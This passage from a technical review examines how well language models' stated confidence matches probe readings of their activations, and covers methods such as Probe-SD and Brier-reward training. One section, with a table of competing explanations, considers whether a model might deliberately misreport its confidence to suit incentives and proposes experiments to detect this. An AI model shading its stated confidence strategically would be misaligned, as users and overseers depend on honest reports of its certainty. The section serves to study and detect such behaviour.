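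Xia and colleagues ran the missing kind of test. They took words that a model had failed to name in 21 attempts, told the model the first letter, and asked again. One definition described countries managing their international relations without input from others. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times. When told that the word began with u, it answered "unilateralism" in all 20 samples.

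When given the first letter, the six models produced 61.6% of the missing English words overall. They produced 11.2% in another 20 attempts without a hint, and less than 5% when given a wrong first letter. In Chinese, giving the first character raised the rate from 4.5% to 34.3%.

A hint might work just by narrowing the search, so the researchers also gave the first letters of other targets. The models never produced the invented words in 1,600 English attempts. They produced wrong answers that were real words and at least partly fitted the definition for 14% to 21% of definitions, and the right word for 53% to 73% of the same ones. They also produced the right English word clearly more often than rival words that fitted the definition equally well, though this comparison used only 44 definitions and found no difference in Chinese. So the models do have many of these words in a usable form,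 whether they retrieve them directly or search for one that fits.

The result may not extend to questions like York's. When the researchers tried first-letter hints on 300 questions about capitals, chemical elements and multiplication, the hints recovered only 2% of the answers that the models had failed to give but could pick out of four options.

After a failed attempt, models could say that the word was on the tip of their tongue, but these reports didn't help identify the recoverable words. Models were about as likely to say this for words they could later recognise as for words they couldn't (odds ratio 1.06, interval 0.75 to 1.50).

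### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe can also find information that has no effect on what the model does. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that correctness was decodable even at positions where changing the activations had no effect on stated confidence. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer identified the correct candidate in 74% of the trials where the model chose the wrong one, compared with about 2% for guessing. That is strong evidence that the information was present, even though the model did not use it to choose correctly.

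The usual test is steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations as the model runs. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) tried this on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in text over several passes instead of from left to right. Moving the activations along the probe's direction changed how strongly the model endorsed its answer but not how often it was right. Oddly, pushing towards "correct" lowered endorsement. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* also found no dependable improvement from steering.

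These failures are stronger evidence against latent knowledge of the right answer, which steering might be expected to bring out, than against latent doubt about the current answer. If the activations contain only doubt, there may be no better answer to find, so experiments should measure whether the model lowers its confidence or abstains.

Goel and colleagues found a similar separation when they removed the altered value from arithmetic problems. The share of cases their probe flagged fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy didn't rise in proportion. The probe had detected a real feature of the problems, though not necessarily the one that caused the wrong answers.

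### Accuracy and stated confidence as separate directions

The fourth claim comes from Miao and Ungar (2026), who argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that the model's stated confidence is wrong because the model fails to read out information already in its activations.

Researchers fitted one linear probe to predict how often a model would solve a problem, measured over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of the model's activations. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between the two probes stayed below 0.04 at every layer. All the cosine figures come from one model, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has not been trained to follow instructions.

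A cosine near zero between two probe directions is weaker evidence than it seems. Qwen2.5-7B's activation vectors have 3,584 numbers each, so the cosine between two random directions is typically only about 1/√3,584 = 0.017 away from zero. More importantly, probes with perpendicular directions can still give closely related scores. Suppose one probe uses only the first activation and another uses only the second. Their cosine is exactly 0, but if the two activations have a correlation of 0.8, so do the scores.

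Villuri and colleagues also show, in a real model, that the angle between two directions can be a poor guide to the information they carry. In their 4-billion-parameter model, the direction that determines whether the answer is YES or NO had a cosine of only 0.26 with the direction from the average invalid case to the average valid one, yet it separated the two groups as well as the best probe direction did.

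Miao and Ungar's further checks are more convincing. They removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy from the activations, and a new probe for stated confidence still explained 96% to 99% as much variance as before. This suggests that stated confidence in this model depends very little on what the accuracy probe uses.

Miao and Ungar found that the form of the request changed how activations for confidence related to those for accuracy. They took the difference in average activations between high and low confidence and compared it with the same difference for high and low accuracy. The cosine between these differences reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating, but fell as low as −0.63 when it asked for a rating and a solution together, so activations typical of high confidence resembled those typical of low accuracy.

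They call this reasoning contamination, and suggest that the effort of solving a hard problem inflates the model's confidence. But under the joint prompt the model gives its rating first, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so written reasoning can't have caused the reversal. The reversal is also not an argument against asking for confidence after the answer, which Kale found to be more accurate in nearly every setting.

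In the steering experiments on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, the researchers built a confidence direction from 11 versions of the prompt, ranging from very cautious to confident, and added different amounts of it to the activations. On mathematics problems, moving from the most negative setting to the most positive raised average stated confidence from 18 to 86 for Llama, from 23 to 99 for Mistral and from 29 to 93 for Qwen.

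This shows that the direction controls the stated number, but not that the model's information about accuracy could affect it. A more direct test would change the activations along the accuracy direction and check whether the stated number changes too. The researchers instead used the accuracy probe to choose how far to steer the activations for each question. Mistral's ECE on mathematics fell from 0.351 to 0.033, but the improvement came from an outside probe, trained and recalibrated on labels, whose estimate could have been reported directly without steering.

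### A number that expresses willingness to commit

The stated number may accurately report something other than the chance of being right. Kumaran tests this idea in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

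Kumaran used AUROC to compare how well each channel predicted correctness and that later choice. Stated confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 on average over 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt. For token probability, the average difference was indistinguishable from zero.

Confidence could predict abstention better than correctness for a mechanical reason. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below some level, its confidence will predict abstention almost perfectly, however poorly it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could explain. In the four models that answered without reasoning at length, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49.

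Something unrelated to correctness, which Kumaran calls readiness to commit, therefore affects both the stated confidence and the later choice. The data don't quite justify that name, because a random error in the model's assessment of its answer would produce the same pattern if it lasted from one step to the next. The method also assumes that token probability captures most of the evidence about correctness. That is doubtful for reasoning models, where stated confidence was the better predictor of correctness in four of seven comparisons.

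Activations in Google's Gemma 4 31B support Kumaran's reading. A probe of activations from just after the model had answered, before any mention of abstaining, predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. A second probe predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66, about the same as the stated and token-based scores combined. The activations therefore added substantial information to those scores about whether the model would abstain, but almost none about whether it was right. Steering along the part of the confidence direction unrelated to token probability changed how often the model abstained. Kumaran ran this steering test only on Gemma 4 because the confidence and token-probability directions in Gemma 3 were too similar to separate.

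If stated confidence works this way, it measures something different from a correctness probe, so a gap between the two is not evidence of concealment.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation of a persistent gap predicts a different result in at least one experiment.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The labels taught the probe which questions are hard | Add the probe to a regression that includes difficulty and other models' failures | Predictions don't improve |
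| The probe uses surface cues | Compare right and wrong answers made of the same words | The probe's lead disappears |
| The route from activations to words is poor | Use the output probabilities, worked examples or a partial hint | The right information appears in the output |
| The number expresses willingness to commit | Remove the part of the number that evidence of correctness accounts for | The remainder predicts later choices but not correctness |
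| The model misreports deliberately | Change what a high number achieves and leave the question alone | The number changes to suit, while the other channels stay the same |

Several explanations for a disagreement can be true at once. In Villuri and colleagues' logic task, surface cues raised the probe's score, and a badly placed threshold hid a real verdict.

Deliberate misreporting needs the most evidence, because every other explanation in the table also predicts a gap. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) distinguishes showing that an answer is false from showing that a model is being strategically deceptive. Villuri and colleagues found that the base version of their smallest model said YES to nearly everything, even though it hadn't been trained to please people, which suggests that such training is not the only cause of confident wrong answers.

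Sarfati and colleagues call their probe a lie detector, based on an experiment in which they removed news articles from the prompt one at a time. In 460 cases, the stated probability moved by more than 0.05, and in 107 of those the written reasoning changed no more than it usually does between runs. The probe score moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of the 107. This makes the probe useful for finding explanations that leave out an influence. But the stated probability revealed a change in all of these cases, and the experiment included no incentive to hide the article's effect.

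A better test would ask about York under two sets of instructions. The first would warn that the system discards any answer with a stated confidence below 80, and the second would say that it sends every answer to a checker regardless of confidence. If the stated confidence were 90 under the first and 60 under the second, while the sampled answers and the recalibrated probe score stayed the same, the difference might still be an effect of wording, since Zhang and colleagues found that irrelevant remarks raised stated confidence. A third version, with an irrelevant warning of the same length, would help to rule that out. The probe would also need checking on labelled answers under each set of instructions, because changing the prompt also changes the activations.

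## Training a model to state what its other channels show

Pooling requires every channel each time the model answers. A developer can instead train the model once, so that its stated number matches the score another channel would have given. The user then gets a better number from a single reply. Steering the stated number also worked, but it requires access to the activations at every use.

Xi and colleagues built such a method because Qwen3-14B's stated confidence was much less well calibrated than the probe's estimate. The probe was trained on TriviaQA. On three other question sets, its ECE was between 0.014 and 0.078, while the ECE of the stated confidence was between 0.436 and 0.661.

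### Copying the probe

The method, probe-guided self-distillation or Probe-SD, has five steps.

1. Qwen3-14B answers 15,000 TriviaQA questions 20 times each, at a high temperature, and states its confidence each time.
2. The probe scores all 300,000 answers.
3. A program replaces each stated number with the probe score, both after the answer and wherever the reasoning mentions it.
4. A second language model rates how well the wording fits the new number. For each question, the researchers keep the first answer with the top rating.
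5. They fine-tune the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of these examples, which means continuing its training on them.

In the York example, "My confidence is around 85%" becomes "around 66%" and the final 85 becomes 66, but the answer is still York. The fourth step removes examples in which an answer is described as definitely true in the reasoning but then given a confidence of 35.

The table compares Probe-SD with other ways to improve the stated number. "Elsewhere" is the average over the three other question sets.

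| Source of the score | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, elsewhere | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated number | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.825 | 0.715 |
| The same after isotonic regression | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.825 | 0.714 |
| Trained on empirical accuracy | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Trained on sampled agreement | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.876 | 0.753 |
| Trained on probe scores (Probe-SD) | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.928 | 0.783 |
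| The probe itself, on the original model | 0.014 | 0.062 | 0.948 | 0.795 |

On TriviaQA, isotonic regression lowers ECE even more than Probe-SD does, with far less work. But it can't improve the ranking, and its map fits the other sets badly. Nearly all of Probe-SD's improvement in calibration comes from replacing the numbers in its training examples. When the researchers fine-tuned on the same kind of examples with the original numbers left in, ECE stayed at 0.159 on TriviaQA and 0.522 elsewhere.

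The probe may not be necessary. ConfTuner, an earlier method, trains the final stated confidence directly on right-or-wrong labels with a form of the Brier score. In a single run by Xi and colleagues, it did better than Probe-SD on the other sets by AUROC (0.815) and Brier score (0.136 against 0.147), though its ECE was slightly worse. Its main fault was inconsistency. When a response's reasoning also mentioned a confidence, that number differed from the final one by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for Probe-SD.

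### Ranking questions and ranking answers

The probe's AUROC was 0.948 over all TriviaQA answers, but only 0.650 within questions across the four sets. Both figures can be true because AUROC compares pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and very few of the TriviaQA pairs come from the same question. Of the 10,000 TriviaQA answers, about 7,290 were right and 2,710 wrong, which makes nearly 20 million pairs. Only 266 questions had both right and wrong answers. With ten answers each, a question can supply at most 5 × 5 = 25 pairs, so at most 6,650 pairs, or about one in 3,000, compare answers to the same question. A probe could order those pairs at random and its overall AUROC would hardly change.

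Choosing an answer depends entirely on those rare pairs. Xi and colleagues drew 32 answers per question and chose the one with the highest probe score. This answer was right on 77.8% of TriviaQA questions, compared with 77.1% for majority voting, and on 45.8% of NQ-open questions, compared with 49.2%. At least one of the 32 answers was right on 87.9% of TriviaQA questions and 69.5% of NQ-open questions, so both methods often chose a wrong answer when a right one was available.

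A variant of the method therefore gives every answer to a question the same target, the average of that question's 20 probe scores. ECE fell further, to 0.012 on TriviaQA and 0.099 elsewhere. But York and Glasgow would then have the same target, so the trained number is mainly a forecast of whether the model knows the answer. It is much more useful for deciding whether to answer or abstain than for choosing between two candidate answers.

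### Why a less accurate label can teach better

Empirical accuracy, one of the rival labels in the table, is the share of a question's samples that are right. With ten samples per question, it estimated the model's true accuracy with a typical error of 0.077, compared with 0.187 for the average probe score. Training on empirical accuracy nevertheless gave a worse result.

To find out why, Xi and colleagues trained on two kinds of hybrid labels. The first kept the order of the empirical-accuracy labels but took its values from the probe labels, which are less extreme. It gave an ECE of 0.233 on the other sets, no better than the 0.228 from a fresh run with ordinary empirical-accuracy labels. The second kept the probe's order but took its values from empirical accuracy, and it gave an ECE of 0.145. Most of the benefit therefore comes from how the probe ranks the examples. Almost all of the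 improvement was on questions that the models hardly ever answered correctly.

Xi and colleagues suggest that probe labels are easier to learn than labels based on empirical accuracy. The probe computes its score from the activations, so a model with similar activations can learn to reproduce it on new questions. The activations may not reflect whether the model knows a particular fact, and then the model can fit an accuracy label only by memorising it. Results on 1,000 training questions are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The stated confidence of the model trained on probe labels had a correlation of 0.92 with those labels, while that of the model trained on empirical accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with its accuracy labels.

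Of the three labels, only sampled agreement needs no answer key. Its disadvantage may depend on the model. For Ministral-3-8B, a smaller model from Mistral, ECE on the other sets was 0.169 with agreement labels and 0.140 with probe labels.

### A training set with no doubt in it

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes a failed attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on its own sampled answers. The preregistered plan was to draw ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and set the target confidence by how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Despite the title, this target measures empirical accuracy rather than self-consistency, so it requires an answer key.

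The training set included only the 1,107 questions for which the model's most common answer out of ten was right, to avoid teaching it false answers. For 963 of them, all ten answers were right, so 87% of the examples had the same target of 95%. The model learned to state a high number whatever the question. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, a result that required stopping under the study's own rules.

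Restoring the other 893 questions, a fix that was not registered in advance, raised AUROC to 0.774, while a control with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. The model's stated confidences were now nearly all 5% or 95%, and those answers were right 22% and 77% of the time, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. Recalibration could correct these two values but couldn't create any in between. Accuracy also fell by about 7.5 percentage points, but it fell just as much in the failed version, so training on wrong answers probably wasn't the cause.

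Probe-SD's wording filter can cause a milder form of the same problem. Ministral's reasoning often contained several conflicting confidence numbers when the probe score was low, and only about 19% of answers with a probe score below 0.2 passed the filter. Choosing the final examples to restore the missing hard questions and wrong answers lowered Ministral's average ECE from 0.123 to 0.105.

### Reinforcement learning with a Brier reward

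Reinforcement learning needs no target number. The model answers, receives a reward, and training makes highly rewarded responses more common. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the stated number has no effect on it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier penalty, a method they call RLCR:

reward = y − (s − y)²

where y is 1 or 0 as before and s is the stated confidence. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

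p − (s − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (s − p)²

This is largest at s = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one would lose this second property. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 0.5 would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would get a higher reward of 0.

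Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. Accuracy was 63.0% and ECE was 0.37 after ordinary training, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 after RLCR. On six other question sets, ECE was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after RLCR. After RLCR, the model still gave high confidence to contradictory answers, especially on new kinds of question.

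Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used the same reward, which works out to 2s − s² for right answers and −s² for wrong ones. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049. They argue that training strengthens a confidence signal already in the model, because activations at the position of the stated number became more clearly ordered from low to high confidence. But activations there are bound to change in some such way when the stated numbers become more varied, so the change is weak evidence about where the information came from.

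The method can stall if the model almost never states a low number. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three reasoning models stated confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers the model produces, and its effect on each number is proportional to how often that number appears. Xi and colleagues had this problem when they trained Qwen3-14B with an RLCR-style reward. Average confidence was still above 0.9 after 437 training steps, though they had done little tuning.

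To fix this, Wang and colleagues propose fine-tuning the model before RLCR, with equal numbers of examples for each target value. The target is half the question's empirical accuracy plus half the answer's outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). In the invented York samples, 30% of the answers are right, so Glasgow gets 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.65 and York gets 0.15. The average target is still 0.3, but right and wrong answers now have different targets. With this step, RLCR's ECE on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects. AUROC rose by 0.040 and 0.019 respectively. The AUROC gains don't show whether the model learned to tell apart answers to the same question, because overall AUROC barely depends on that ability.

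### What training does to the pool

Training can make the stated number much better on its own but make the pooled estimate worse. This could happen in the earlier invented example if training turned the stated number into the probe score plus unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Error variance of the stated number | 0.0400 | 0.0169 |
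| Error correlation with the probe | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Best weight on the stated number | 0.21 | 0 |
| Error variance of the best pool | 0.0123 | 0.0144 |

The training more than halves the error variance for someone who sees only the text. If they already had the probe, pooling the two channels now has almost no benefit, because together they are equivalent to about 1.04 independent channels.

Training a model's stated confidence to match another channel also makes agreement between the two weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose both give an answer a 0.9 probability of being correct, the base rate is 0.5, and the within-group correlation of their signals was 0.2 before training. Pooling their log-odds using that correlation gives 0.975. If one score is now a copy of the other, the right figure is 0.9, so the old formula would put the chance of error at 2.5% when it is 10%.

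In practice, trained models copy the probe score imperfectly. Xi and colleagues compared Probe-SD with a model trained in the same way on the original stated numbers. The correlation with the probe score was 0.91 for Probe-SD and 0.77 for the comparison model on TriviaQA, and 0.76 and 0.47 on SimpleQA. These are correlations between scores, so they can't replace a measurement of the errors.

The trained model's stated confidence can also differ from the probe's estimate on a new subject. On the competition math problems in MATH-500, the TriviaQA probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.398 on the original model's answers, while the Probe-SD model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.053 on its own answers. The error correlation therefore needs to be measured again on each subject, using a new probe fitted to the trained model's activations.

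Probe-SD copies the probe's failure to detect firm misconceptions. Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer in every order, its average stated confidence was 0.89 and the probe score 0.67. The Probe-SD model stated 0.69 on its own answers of this kind. So training removed most of the gap between stated confidence and probe score that might have prompted a check, while the answers were still wrong about 95% of the time.

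The gap between the original model's stated confidence and its probe was less useful as a safeguard than it seems. The model stated 0.94 even for answers that were right in every order, so its stated confidence hardly varied, and nearly all the information in the gap came from the probe. Training could lose more information with a model like Eternis-Forecaster, whose stated probabilities ranked forecasts as well as its probe did and may have held different information.

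The case for training is strong for people who see only the model's text. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* points out that a model that claims 95% certainty but is right half the time gives its users no reason to seek a second opinion. These users can't run a probe, so they lose nothing if training makes the probe less useful as a separate check. They can still draw samples, which is a reason to train on probe scores and keep sampled agreement as the separate check. Xi and colleagues also used sampling to improve a trained model's stated confidence. Averaging it over eight runs that gave the same answer lowered its Brier score from 0.089 to 0.076.

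A developer with access to the activations has less to gain from this training, because the probe on the original model was better calibrated than the model trained to copy it. Keeping the original model available preserves its stated confidence as a separate channel, but requires one more request per answer.

The test of whether any of this training has worked is the Brier score on new labelled answers, both for the trained number alone and for the pool that includes it. Closer agreement between the channels is a poor measure, because a model that repeats one answer and always states 95 has channels in perfect agreement even when that answer is wrong. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for training models to be consistent with themselves, but they warn of such degenerate solutions and note that calibration needs an outside source of truth.
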